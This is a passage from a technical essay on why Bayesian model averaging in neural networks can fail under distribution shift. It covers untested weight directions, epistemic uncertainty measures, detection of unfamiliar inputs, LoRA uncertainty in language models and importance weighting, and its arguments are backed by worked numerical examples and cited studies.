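| 1 | 0.083 | 1.083 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.76 | 37% |
| 10 | 3.51 | 4.51 | 46% |

Averaging does not remove the effect of the zero-mean noise, because the ReLU sets negative draws to zero and passes positive ones through. As $s$ grows, the average output approaches $0.4s+h/2$. This is linear in $h$, so it lacks the bend at zero that lets the network represent nonlinear functions. It also includes an offset, $0.4s$, that grows with the corruption. The next layer multiplies these offsets by weights it learned from images without them.

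If one border pixel is bright enough, its random weights determine each sampled network's output, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Izmailov and colleagues prove a version of this for priors that confine the other weights to a bounded range. Except where classes nearly tie, each network then gives every image the same class, whatever the digit.

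Models that are linear in their parameters largely avoid this problem. In Bayesian linear regression, the average prediction equals the prediction of the average weights, which are also the MAP weights, so an input in an unfamiliar direction widens the forecast without moving its centre. A yes-or-no classifier that passes a linear score through a logistic curve behaves similarly. Suppose a score of 2 gives "yes" a probability of 88 percent. If untested weights add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the score, the average probability falls to 72 percent, but "yes" is still the more probable answer. BMA keeps the label and lowers the confidence, as its advocates hope. In a ReLU network, the noise enters before the ReLU, so averaging can change the label too.

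### Directions in which the training data never vary

A pixel that is always black is easy to delete, but other dependencies among inputs have the same effect and are harder to spot. Suppose two thermometers always agree in training. The data determine the sum of their weights in each neuron, but not the difference. The MAP solution gives both thermometers the same weight, so if one later reads a degree too high and the other a degree too low, the errors cancel. They don't cancel in a posterior sample, because the two weights differ at random.

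Proposition 2 covers every dependency of this kind. Suppose the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance $\alpha^2$, and every training input satisfies the same linear equation:

$$\sum_i c_i x^i=c_0,\qquad\text{scaled so that}\quad c_0^2+\sum_i c_i^2=1$$

Then in every first-layer neuron the combination

$$w_j^c=\sum_i c_i w_{ij}-c_0 b_j$$

keeps its prior distribution, $\mathcal N(0,\alpha^2)$, and the MAP solution sets it to zero. The minus sign comes from treating the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The equation then reads $\sum_i c_i x^i-c_0\cdot 1=0$, so the training inputs have no component along the direction $(c_1,\dots,c_m,-c_0)$.

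To prove the proposition, Izmailov and colleagues rotate the coordinates until this direction is one of the axes. Independent Gaussian priors with equal variances are unchanged by rotation, and the new coordinate is zero in every training input, like a pixel that is always black, so Lemma 1 applies. If a test input breaks the equation, so that $\sum_i c_i x^i-c_0=\delta$, the neuron's input gains $\delta\,w_j^c$, a random term with standard deviation $\alpha|\delta|$. For the two thermometers, with $\alpha=0.1$ and errors of one degree, this standard deviation is only 0.14, whereas the damage in images comes from breaking many equations at once.

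The dependency doesn't have to be exact either. In a linear regression with noise variance 1, prior variance $\alpha^2$ and $n$ observations, the posterior variance of a weight along a direction in which the inputs have variance $v$ is $1/(1/\alpha^2+nv)$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 60,000 observations, this is still about half the prior variance if the inputs' standard deviation along that direction is 0.04. The figures for a network will differ, but it can take an enormous dataset to determine the weights along a direction in which the images barely vary.

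Convolutional networks need a separate version of this result because a filter applies the same weights to every small patch of the image. A weight that multiplies a black pixel at the border also multiplies bright pixels in the middle, so black borders alone don't leave any weight unconstrained by the data. A convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected layer applied to each patch, so Proposition 3 replaces "every training input" with "every patch of every training image", including any padding at the edges. If all the patches satisfy the same linear equation, the posterior for the corresponding combination of filter weights and bias is the same as its prior.

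This explains some of the benchmark results. Moving a digit hardly changes the set of patches, and HMC with a convolutional network performed well on moved digits. Gaussian noise adds variation in all directions and breaks every dependency. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed both effects by measuring how the original and altered images, and their patches, vary along the directions found in the training set.

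Dependencies can also arise deeper in the network. If a neuron outputs zero for every training image, its outgoing weights keep their prior, given the weights in earlier layers. Harmful dependencies don't have to be linear. In a network that multiplies powers of its inputs instead of adding them, they are equations between products. A dependency matters when the architecture turns it into a combination of weights that has no effect on the network's outputs for the training data.

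### Testing the explanation

Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Izmailov and colleagues computed them for the MNIST images and patches and projected the first-layer weights onto them. Along components with little or no variance, the weights in the posterior samples had almost exactly the prior's spread, while the MAP weights were near zero. This held for both the fully connected and the convolutional network.

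They then added noise to the test digits along either the 50 components with the most variance or the 50 with the least. MAP and BMA were similarly robust to noise along the high-variance components, but along the low-variance ones MAP was very robust and BMA was not. This is their most informative test because it reproduces the gap by changing only the direction of the noise.

The explanation also predicts that averaging will do badly when the training set is tiny, even without shift. Fifty images can vary in at most 49 directions, so at least 735 of the 784 directions in an MNIST image go untested, and test digits will vary in many of them. Trained on 50 images, the fully connected network reached 53.4 percent accuracy with HMC and 66.4 percent with MAP. With 100 images, the figures were 65.4 and 74.3 percent, and with 1,000 they were 90.3 and 90.2. The border pixels are still untested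 at 1,000 images, but they are black in the test digits too. Izmailov and colleagues give no error bars for this experiment, and a prior that is too wide in every direction might also cause low accuracy with 50 images.

Later work also supports this account. In *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, Wang and Aitchison (2022) kept the HMC weight samples of the CIFAR-10 network unchanged and transformed the signals that corrupted images produce inside the network, so that their means and correlations matched those from training images. If HMC loses because corrupted images stray into untested directions, this correction should help HMC more than it helps other methods. Accuracy rose by 24.6 points for HMC and 12.4 for a deep ensemble, after which the two performed very similarly. Because the transformation uses a batch of corrupted test images, the experiment tests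 the mechanism but is not a fair comparison with methods that see no such images.

*Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) reports the same weakness in a newer sampler whose predictions on CIFAR-10 resemble HMC's. The sampler was competitive on mildly corrupted images, but its accuracy fell sharply as the corruption increased, and a deep ensemble beat it at every level of corruption.

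Some failures need another explanation. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the worst results came from fog and changed brightness, which raise the average pixel by 0.89 and 1.44 standard deviations. Adding a constant to every pixel shifts a filter's output by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights. If the shift is strongly negative, the filter's ReLU outputs zero across the whole image. A prior that suppresses weights in low-variance directions raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7 to 58.3 percent but made little difference under fog or changed brightness. Izmailov and colleagues treat these two corruptions as a separate problem.

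Outside the training distribution, HMC also doesn't always lose to methods that need less compute. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that HMC with ReLU networks had a lower prediction error there than any network trained with mean-field variational inference, although it became overconfident. This is consistent with the propositions, which predict harm only if the shift breaks a dependency in the training inputs.

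*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also mentions doubts about whether the large HMC chains fully explored the posterior. These doubts apply more to the benchmark accuracies than to the mechanism. Lemma 1 describes the exact posterior, so even a perfect sampler would draw random weights for the black pixels.

### Why the approximations escape

Deep ensembles average several approximate MAP solutions, each of which ignores the untested directions. Several other approximations also stay close to MAP, though less obviously. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through late in training. By then, weight decay has shrunk the untested combinations, which were usually small to begin with, so the Gaussian is very narrow along them. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons in both training and testing. The full network is roughly a MAP solution, and if it ignores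 a direction, so do the smaller networks left after dropout.

In variational inference, a Gaussian with an unrestricted covariance matrix could match the prior along every untested direction, and Izmailov and colleagues show that it would then fail in the same way as the exact posterior. A mean-field Gaussian cannot match a distribution that is tight in one diagonal direction and wide in another, because it treats the weights as independent.

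The thermometers show what it does instead. Suppose that for one neuron the exact posterior is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.01 along the tested direction, where both weights rise together, and 0.1 along the untested one, where one rises as the other falls. The best mean-field fit gives each weight a variance equal to one over the matching diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix:

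$$\frac{1}{\tfrac12\left(\frac1{0.01^2}+\frac1{0.1^2}\right)}=\frac1{5050}\approx 0.014^2$$

The approximation's standard deviation along the untested direction is therefore 0.014, about a seventh of the correct value. The approximation is more robust than the exact posterior because it underestimates the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

Black pixels are the exception because the untested direction there belongs to a single weight, so the mean-field fit can match the prior exactly. On MNIST digits with Gaussian noise, mean-field inference scored between HMC and MAP, which is consistent with it only partly avoiding the problem. Mean-field inference also isn't guaranteed to avoid the problem in very large models. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) found that in linear regression with more parameters than the data can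 determine, the mean-field solution reverts to the prior as the number of dimensions grows.

Approximating the posterior can also make averaging perform worse. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, examined the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around a single trained network. They split the weight space into directions that change the network's training predictions, to first order, and directions that do not. In the second group, the Gaussian's spread comes entirely from the prior. The sets of weights that give identical predictions are curved in a real network, but the Gaussian spreads along straight lines, so its samples leave those sets and fit even the training data badly. Replacing the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights fixes this, because moving along those lines then leaves the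 training predictions unchanged. Since the model is now linear in its weights, sampling them also no longer changes its average output under domain shift.

Randomness in a network is not harmful in itself. In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) used MAP estimates for the weights and multiplied each neuron's signal by a random factor. They compared two such networks on CIFAR-10, one starting with random factors twice as variable as the other's. The more variable network had the better log score on clean images and at every level of corruption. Their explanation is that the random factors resemble corruption of the inputs, so the network learns to cope with such corruption during training. The training data do not teach the network to cope with randomness in a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every training image.

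### Is this misspecification?

Izmailov and colleagues call their problem "orthogonal" to the failures that Minka, Domingos and Masegosa described. Those failures arise when the model class contains no good model and the posterior contracts. Here the class contains a reasonable solution, which MAP finds, and averaging fails because the posterior does not contract. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that the model is well specified. Although the MAP network is more robust than HMC's average, its many errors on noisy digits show that it is still far from the true relation between images and labels.

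The prior is also open to criticism. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) lists an appropriate prior among the assumptions behind the standard posterior that often don't match how people use machine learning. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) cites earlier work that describes the usual Gaussian prior, with the same variance for every weight, as often "unintentionally informative". For MNIST, such a prior implausibly implies that a corner pixel affects a digit's class as much as a central pixel does.

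The guarantee for exact BMA supports this criticism. It extends from log score to accuracy if the forecaster picks the class to which BMA gives the highest probability. With a suitable prior, then, MAP could beat BMA only by luck, whether with 50 training images or on noisy images. Luck is an unlikely explanation because researchers give a noisy digit the label of the clean digit beneath it. This labeling assumes that noise at the border doesn't change what the digit is, and the Gaussian prior doesn't include that assumption.

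So "prior misspecification" is a fair name, provided that it doesn't hide the role of the data. The same unsuitable prior covers the pixels in the middle, but 60,000 images correct it there, while nothing corrects it at the border. More data of the same kind will not help with this failure, or with the failure of a class that contains no good model. A better prior or training images that vary at the border can help with the first failure, but not the second.

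### Principled or lucky?

MAP's robustness depends on where the prior density peaks, which depends on how the model is parameterized. MAP sets a dead pixel's weight to zero because the Gaussian density is highest there, and at zero the network ignores the pixel. Suppose a programmer instead stores the cube root of each weight, $u=w^{1/3}$, and leaves the prior beliefs about $w$ unchanged. The BMA forecast stays the same, but the prior density of $u$ is proportional to $u^2e^{-u^6/2\alpha^2}$, which is zero at $u=0$ and peaks where $w=\pm\alpha\sqrt{2/3}$. With $\alpha=0.1$, MAP would give every dead pixel a weight of plus or minus 0.082 and would be nearly as fragile as a posterior sample.

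Part of the robustness comes from the small values at which weights usually start, rather than from the prior. A dead pixel's weight gets no gradient from the data, so without weight decay it stays at its starting value. Izmailov and colleagues found that SGD without weight decay was still competitive under shift, but that starting from larger values reduced robustness on most corruptions. A starting range of about ±0.17 has the same standard deviation as their prior, so a network trained this way from that range would have border weights as noisy as a posterior sample's. They also found that L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses curvature information, did comparatively badly under shift, and that a simple penalty on the weights did not improve it.

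One defense of MAP is that it is sensible to ignore an input until there is evidence for it. Wang and Aitchison suspect that this rule suits images, in which low-variance directions are probably uninformative. But they point out that Arnold Zellner's well-known 1986 prior for regression instead allows larger weights where the inputs vary little. They think this prior is more appropriate when informative inputs have very different scales. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* starts from another principle, that a prior should be as spread out as existing knowledge permits. But in its experiments, spreading the weights over every value consistent with the data generally reduced test performance.

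Whether MAP or BMA forecasts better depends on how the untested input affects the outcome. In the yes-or-no classifier with a score of 2, one input might be a warning light that stayed dark throughout training. When the light comes on, MAP still forecasts 88 percent, while BMA, with a prior standard deviation of 3 on the light's weight, forecasts 72 percent. If the light is irrelevant and 88 percent is correct, BMA's expected log score is 0.08 nats worse than MAP's. If the light reverses the score to −2, so that the true probability is 12 percent, BMA's expected log score is 0.74 nats better. If these are the only two possibilities, BMA has the better expected score once the chance of a reversal exceeds about 10 percent. The chance may be higher than that for a warning light, but it is far lower for a speck of noise in the corner of a digit image.

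## Does the posterior at least warn that an input is unfamiliar?

Even though BMA sometimes predicts badly after a shift, its posterior might still be useful as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. In the warning-light example, BMA's confidence fell when the untested light came on, and that drop might prompt someone to check more closely.

A method can be accurate on shifted inputs but poorly calibrated, or do well on both and still fail to detect that the inputs are unfamiliar. Accuracy requires the right answer, calibration requires probabilities that match the frequencies on those inputs, and detection requires a score that is higher on inputs unlike the training data. For example, a digit with a speck of noise in the corner is unfamiliar but easy to read, so a classifier that reads it with justified confidence is accurate and calibrated but doesn't flag it as unfamiliar. Izmailov, Nicholson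 and colleagues trained a fully connected network on digits in which ten added pixels revealed the class, then tested it without that cue. HMC was more accurate than MAP, at 90.8 against 88.7 percent, but its average log score was worse, at −0.598 against −0.527.

### Disagreement among the admitted models

For classification, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty uses entropy, $H[p]=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$. Entropy is zero for a certain forecast and largest when all classes are equally probable. Write $m$ for the BMA forecast at an input and $p_\theta$ for the forecast of a single model. The measure is the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the forecasts:

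$$H[m]-\int H[p_\theta]\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta=\int \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,m)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

The right-hand side is the part of the expected divergence that BMA cannot reduce without more data. Suppose two models are equally probable, and one gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent while the other gives it 10 percent. The average forecast is 50 percent, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each model's own forecast has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the epistemic part is the difference, 0.368 nats. If both models give 50 percent, the average forecast is the same but the epistemic part is zero.

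This formula does not include the true distribution of outcomes. It measures how much the admitted models disagree, so it can be near zero even when they are all wrong. Models A and B both ignored the input, and B's posterior weight was about two in a billion. The epistemic measure was therefore about a billionth of a nat at every input, including the positive ones, where BMA gave the correct answer a probability of only 26.9 percent. The measure also tends to zero at every input whenever a wrong model's posterior contracts to a single parameter setting.

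The relative size of the posterior standard deviation can still be informative. For a fitted straight line, the standard deviation at $x=3$ is 8.7 times the one at $x=0.5$, however many observations there are and whether or not the truth is straight. A user could rank inputs by unfamiliarity using that ratio, but would be badly misled by reading the standard deviation as the likely size of the error. When the line was fitted to a curve, the standard deviation was 0.034 and the error was about 6.2.

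*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that, under assumptions that make the posterior converge to one setting, the entropy difference estimates how much the forecast's entropy would fall after unlimited new data. A large value therefore means that more data should sharpen the forecast, though not necessarily bring it closer to the truth. In the setups studied, the entropy difference was often a poor estimator of this fall, and the plain entropy of the forecast tended to do better.

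How uncertainty is divided between noise and disagreement also depends on the prior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that a wide prior on the weights favours networks that are nearly certain of their answers. For some ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, their HMC samples alternated between giving the true class a probability near 1 and one near 0. If half the networks give "yes" 99 percent and half give it 1 percent, the measure counts 0.637 of the 0.693 nats of total uncertainty as epistemic. It would do so even if the image were too blurred for any amount of further data to settle the answer.

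### Misfit that looks like noise

The misfit of the straight line fitted to $y=x^2$ entered the posterior as extra noise. This kind of error is central to Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman's argument in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025). They split a forecaster's expected loss into the noise in the outcomes, a bias (the gap between the truth and the forecaster's typical prediction) and a variance (the scatter around that prediction). Bias and variance are both epistemic because better knowledge would reduce them, but disagreement among models can capture only the variance.

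In one demonstration, the true function oscillates rapidly on the left of the input range, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. A deep ensemble of ten networks failed to learn the oscillations. On the left, it overestimated the noise, and its epistemic uncertainty stayed low even though its predictions were systematically wrong. The model class could represent the true function, but regularisation, which in a Bayesian network comes from the prior, prevented the networks from learning it.

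*A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on wind-power forecasting, adds an explicit bias term to the usual split of forecast variance into epistemic and aleatoric parts. It doesn't estimate the bias term, but notes that a misspecified model could make unreliable predictions without high uncertainty even if the other two parts were perfectly separated.

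Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. This suits a posterior that has contracted, but works less well when a wide prior dominates the posterior. The reason is that random border weights in the MNIST networks make their predictions disagree on images with a bright border, even though the border has no bearing on which digit the image shows.

*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) offers a partial reply. Hoarau calls a set of weighted models epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs where the models' predictions have the same distribution, the outcome occurs as often as the mean prediction implies. The variance of the predictions then equals the expected squared distance between a randomly drawn model's prediction and the observed frequency. Hoarau proves that under this condition the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the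 mean, so it cannot reveal a hidden bias. He regards this as compatible with the argument of Jiménez and colleagues that no one can estimate epistemic uncertainty in full, and holds that users can trust it locally, wherever the criterion is met.

Labelled data can test the criterion only for inputs from the same source. Suppose the model class contains every forecast that ignores the input, 51 percent of training inputs are negative, and the outcome is "yes" for exactly those inputs. The posterior contracts to a forecast of 51 percent everywhere. That forecast passes Hoarau's test on the training source with almost zero epistemic uncertainty. If every test input is positive, the forecast is still 51 percent, but "yes" never happens.

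*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that a single posterior cannot fully express ignorance of how the data arose, and calls for broader measures such as sets of probabilities. A set of priors would show that the forecast beyond the data depends on a choice between, for example, a parabola and a tangent. But if the tangent is not among the candidate models, a set of posteriors over parabolas would exclude it just as a single posterior does.

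### Far from the data, the prior sets the disagreement

Even when the model is correct, the functions in the posterior need not disagree on unfamiliar inputs, as D'Angelo and Henning (2021) show in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. They imagine a class of two functions that differ at every input. Data from a small region are enough to identify the right one, and epistemic uncertainty is then zero everywhere, even far from the data. This confidence is justified, but it makes the posterior useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

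To study richer classes without approximation error, they used Gaussian processes, for which the posterior has a closed form. A Gaussian process has a kernel $k(x,x')$, the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. With $K$ for the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, $k_*$ for the vector of kernel values between them and a new input $x^*$, and $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance, the posterior variance of the function at $x^*$ is

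$$k(x^*,x^*)-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

The observed outcomes do not appear in this expression. With a fixed kernel and noise level, the epistemic uncertainty is the same whether the function fits the data well or badly. The kernel alone determines how this uncertainty grows away from the training inputs.

An example with a single observation shows how much the choice of prior matters. Let the prior standard deviation be 1 and the noise standard deviation 0.1. Under the common squared-exponential kernel, whose covariance fades with distance, a length scale of 1 gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.10 at the observed input, 0.80 at a distance of 1 and 1.00 at a distance of 3. Under a kernel for functions that repeat with period 1, it is 0.10 at all three places. The standard deviation rises across these distances only under the first prior, but the second is the better prior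 if the function really does repeat.

D'Angelo and Henning compared several priors on two-dimensional inputs drawn from two clusters. With the squared-exponential kernel, uncertainty was low at the clusters and high elsewhere. They then used the kernels that correspond to infinitely wide neural networks. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers, uncertainty followed the data much less closely. They give two reasons: the prior variance varies across inputs, and they found no sign that the kernel depends on distance. A network with cosine activations behaved much like the squared-exponential kernel. When they ran HMC on finite-width networks, the pattern of uncertainty resembled that of the matching infinite network.

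The prior on the weights mattered as well as the architecture. In a one-dimensional regression, two Gaussian priors for the same network, one of which narrowed as the network got wider, both gave a good fit but very different uncertainty away from the data.

They also tested images of digits, with tasks such as telling 0 from 1. They used 1,000 training images per task and treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1 so that the posterior stayed exact. For an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the most uncertain ordinary test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. The two ranges therefore overlap, but comparing their extremes doesn't show by how much. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge in an earlier version of the study, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, that the computation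 required limited their evidence to low-dimensional problems.

Choosing a better prior is hard. Existing methods can make a network's prior approximate a chosen Gaussian process, but only over a region the designer specifies in advance, and unfamiliar inputs are the most likely to fall outside it. A prior that predicts well can also be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. On data with a known periodic structure, D'Angelo and Henning found that a periodic kernel had about half the test error of a squared-exponential kernel (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty no longer showed where the data were.

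### Detection scores for near-exact posteriors

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested whether their ResNet-20 posterior for CIFAR-10 could detect unfamiliar images. They mixed CIFAR-10 test images with images from another collection and treated a low probability for the top class as a warning. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a stronger warning than a random familiar one, so guessing at random scores 0.5.

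| Source of unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other classes) | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialised detectors. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the known classes. HMC slightly outperformed the ensemble on both collections, so the near-exact posterior can help detect unfamiliar inputs. But HMC scored barely higher on house numbers than on CIFAR-100 images, even though house numbers look much less like CIFAR-10 photographs. The Mahalanobis method's score on house numbers was close to perfect. Given a house number and a CIFAR-10 image, HMC wrongly rates the CIFAR-10 image as less familiar about 12 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for the Mahalanobis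 method.

These figures use top-class confidence, so they don't test the epistemic measure, disagreement, on its own. Top-class confidence also reflects noise, so an ambiguous photo of a cat can trigger the same warning as a house number. D'Angelo and Henning prefer disagreement for this reason, but it is uncertain whether it works better in practice. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) examined ten kinds of ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on shifted images, as expected. But among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for shifted and ordinary images, with differences that were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore added little information beyond the average network's own uncertainty.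 HMC samples might behave differently, because their random untested weights are a source of disagreement that ensembles mostly lack.

Approximate averaging has a better record on natural shifts. In the sleep-scoring study, Sørensen and colleagues found that it often detected unfamiliar recordings and signal artifacts better than a single network did. It was no better at detecting recordings that two human scorers had labelled differently.

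Jiménez and colleagues point out that scores on detection benchmarks of this kind depend on the particular shift as well as on the quality of the uncertainty, and that a method can do well for reasons unrelated to that quality. D'Angelo and Henning add that a few chosen datasets cannot cover everything that isn't training data. They propose instead generating inputs for which the posterior is confident and checking whether those inputs resemble the training data.

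### Calibration after a shift

If BMA's probabilities stayed calibrated on shifted inputs, a separate warning about unfamiliar inputs would matter less. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group forecasts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found that HMC beat MAP on average in both ECE and log score. At high levels of corruption, HMC was much worse than a deep ensemble on both measures, and at the strongest level it was also worse than MAP on both for pixelated images and impulse noise. For the larger ResNet-20, HMC's average log score at the strongest level was slightly worse than MAP's. The near-exact posterior therefore gave better probabilities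 than a single network under mild and moderate shifts, but this advantage shrank or disappeared under severe ones.

Izmailov and colleagues argue against using Bayesian networks only to detect strange inputs while another method makes the predictions. In their view, a good representation of uncertainty should not indicate near-total uncertainty about an image that is slightly altered but still clearly recognisable. They also note that deep ensembles improve on a single network in both detection and accuracy, so users need not choose between the two. A detector might still be useful on its own where a person can take over, but the scores above give little reason to choose HMC over a specialised method for that role.

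### Tests on language models

Nobody can run near-exact BMA on a large language model, so recent work uses an approximate posterior over only the small matrices that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds and trains during fine-tuning. LoRA keeps the billions of original weights fixed, so the posterior doesn't account for any error in them.

The results resemble those for images. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares several LoRA-based uncertainty methods on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The figures for one of them, C-LoRA, trained on the science questions of OpenBookQA, are typical of the difficulty:

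| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (same source) | 86.9% | 6.5% |
| ARC, easier set | 85.5% | 5.6% |
| ARC, harder set | 81.6% | 7.1% |
| Chemistry | 45.6% | 26.5% |
| Physics | 40.4% | 30.3% |

Calibration remained good on similar questions but not on much harder subjects, where accuracy roughly halved and confidence did not fall as much. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) finds that the ranking of methods can change with the size of the shift. A Laplace approximation, added after training, had the best ECE on the training source and under small shifts. Under large shifts, a method that learned its uncertainty during training had the best ECE in three of four subjects, at 11.1 percent in computer science, 12.9 percent in health and 16.5 percent in law.

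*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) reports the two parts of the uncertainty separately. It trains a model to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then presents text from a paraphrase task and from film reviews. Epistemic uncertainty differed between familiar and unfamiliar text, but the part meant to measure noise in the data separated them better, so a user who monitored only epistemic uncertainty would have missed the stronger signal. This is consistent with the claim that a model's noise estimate includes some of its errors, though the experiment was not designed to test it.

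### Can a model check raise the alarm?

Many Bayesian statisticians would object that nobody should rely on an unchecked model. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. If some feature of the real data almost never occurs in the simulations, the model misrepresents that feature.

Such a check works very well for the straight line fitted to $y=x^2$. One suitable statistic is the average outcome in the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1 minus the average in the two outer thirds. For any straight line the expected difference is zero, because the inputs in both groups average 0.5. With 1,000 observations and the learned noise level, simulated differences have a standard deviation of about 0.008. The real data give a difference of about −0.11, which is 13 standard deviations from zero. With 50 observations,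 it would still be about 3 standard deviations from zero. An analyst who ran this check would discard the line and try a curve, so the example exaggerates the danger for anyone who checks their model.

Now suppose that the truth is $y=x$ up to $x=1$ and $y=x^2$ beyond it. The line fits the training data perfectly, but at $x=3$ it predicts about 3, with a predictive standard deviation of 0.10, and the true value is 9. No test on the training data can reveal the bend, whatever the statistic or sample size, because the data have the same distribution whether the truth bends after $x=1$ or stays straight. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate therefore also raises an alarm 5 percent of the time when the bend is present.

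Held-out data from the same source have the same limitation. Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias through held-out validation or domain expertise, but only domain expertise can help beyond $x=1$. D'Angelo and Henning similarly argue that a prior has to encode how to generalise outside the range of the training inputs, because the data cannot determine this.

A single labelled outcome at $x=3$ would reveal the error, because it would fall about 58 predictive standard deviations from the forecast. Without labels, the analyst can still see that 3 lies outside the interval from 0 to 1, even without a posterior. But the analyst would get the same warning if the true relationship stayed linear and the forecast were excellent. For images, it is also unclear what counts as outside. D'Angelo and Henning note that unfamiliar inputs have no universal mathematical definition, so whoever builds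 the detector must decide which differences from the training data matter.

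## What restores some protection, and what does each remedy need?

A single labelled outcome at $x=3$ would show that the line fits only between 0 and 1, but forecasters often have to act before they see one. Several methods offer partial protection without such an outcome. They address different parts of the problem, such as the model the posterior concentrates on, the weights the training data never tested, or the width of the final interval. Most need information that the labelled training data do not supply.

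### Weighting the training data towards the test inputs

An ordinary posterior favours the model that suits the training inputs because every training point counts equally. A forecaster who knows which inputs will be common in use can make those points count more. Let $p_T(x)$ be the density of the test inputs and define the importance weight $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. Shimodaira's paper of 2000 multiplied each observation's log likelihood by its weight. The Bayesian version raises each likelihood term to that power:

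$$p_w(\theta\mid D)\ \propto\ p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)^{w(x_i)}$$

With plenty of data, this posterior concentrates on the models that minimize the average of $w(x)$ times the KL divergence at $x$ over the training inputs. This equals the average KL divergence over the *test* inputs, because $w(x)\,p_S(x)=p_T(x)$. In the example of models A and B, if every test input is positive, the weight is zero at negative inputs and about 2 at positive ones, so B leads by 1,000 nats instead of trailing by 20.

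For the straight line fitted to $y=x^2$, suppose the test inputs still lie between 0 and 1 but have density $2x$, so the weight is $w(x)=2x$. Under the test density, the variance of $x$ is $\tfrac1{18}$ and its covariance with $x^2$ is $\tfrac1{15}$, so the best slope is 1.2. The best line changes from $y=x-\tfrac16$ to $y=1.2x-0.3$, which reduces the average squared misfit over the test inputs from $\tfrac1{180}$ to $\tfrac1{300}$, or by about 0.0022. With 1,000 observations, sampling error adds only about 0.00003 to the weighted line's average squared error, so weighting is well worthwhile.

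More concentrated test inputs increase both the benefit and the drawback of weighting. The last column of the table gives the drawback as the extra labelled data the weighted fit needs to match the ordinary one if the truth is a straight line.

| Test inputs | Largest weight | Squared misfit, ordinary line | Squared misfit, weighted line | Data needed if the line is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
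| Density $2x$ on 0 to 1 | 2 | 0.0056 | 0.0033 | 1.2 times as much |
| Uniform on 0.9 to 1 | 10 | 0.0151 | 0.0000006 | 5.8 times as much |
| At $x=3$ | No weights exist | 38 | – | – |

In the second row, weighting nearly eliminates the misfit, because a short piece of the curve is almost straight. But it discards 90 percent of the data, which could have helped if the line were correct. In the last row, every training input has a test density of zero, so there is nothing to reweight. Gogolashvili and colleagues state the condition formally as absolute continuity, which requires that any region with zero probability under the training distribution also have zero probability under the test distribution.

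Ge and colleagues analysed the weighted maximum-likelihood estimate for wrong models. Let $H_w$ be the average curvature of the log loss over the test inputs, and $G_w$ the average over training inputs of $w(x)^2$ times the outer product of the loss gradient with itself, both at the best setting for the test inputs. When the weights have a finite upper limit and $n$ is large enough, the excess loss on the test distribution is with high probability at most a constant times

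$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_wH_w^{-1})}{n}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. The comparison is with the best model in the class, so the bound doesn't include the misfit that remains even in that model. The squared weights in $G_w$ explain why a few heavily weighted observations can make the estimate unstable. If the model is correct, this trace is never smaller than the corresponding one for ordinary maximum likelihood, which also needs no upper limit on the weights.

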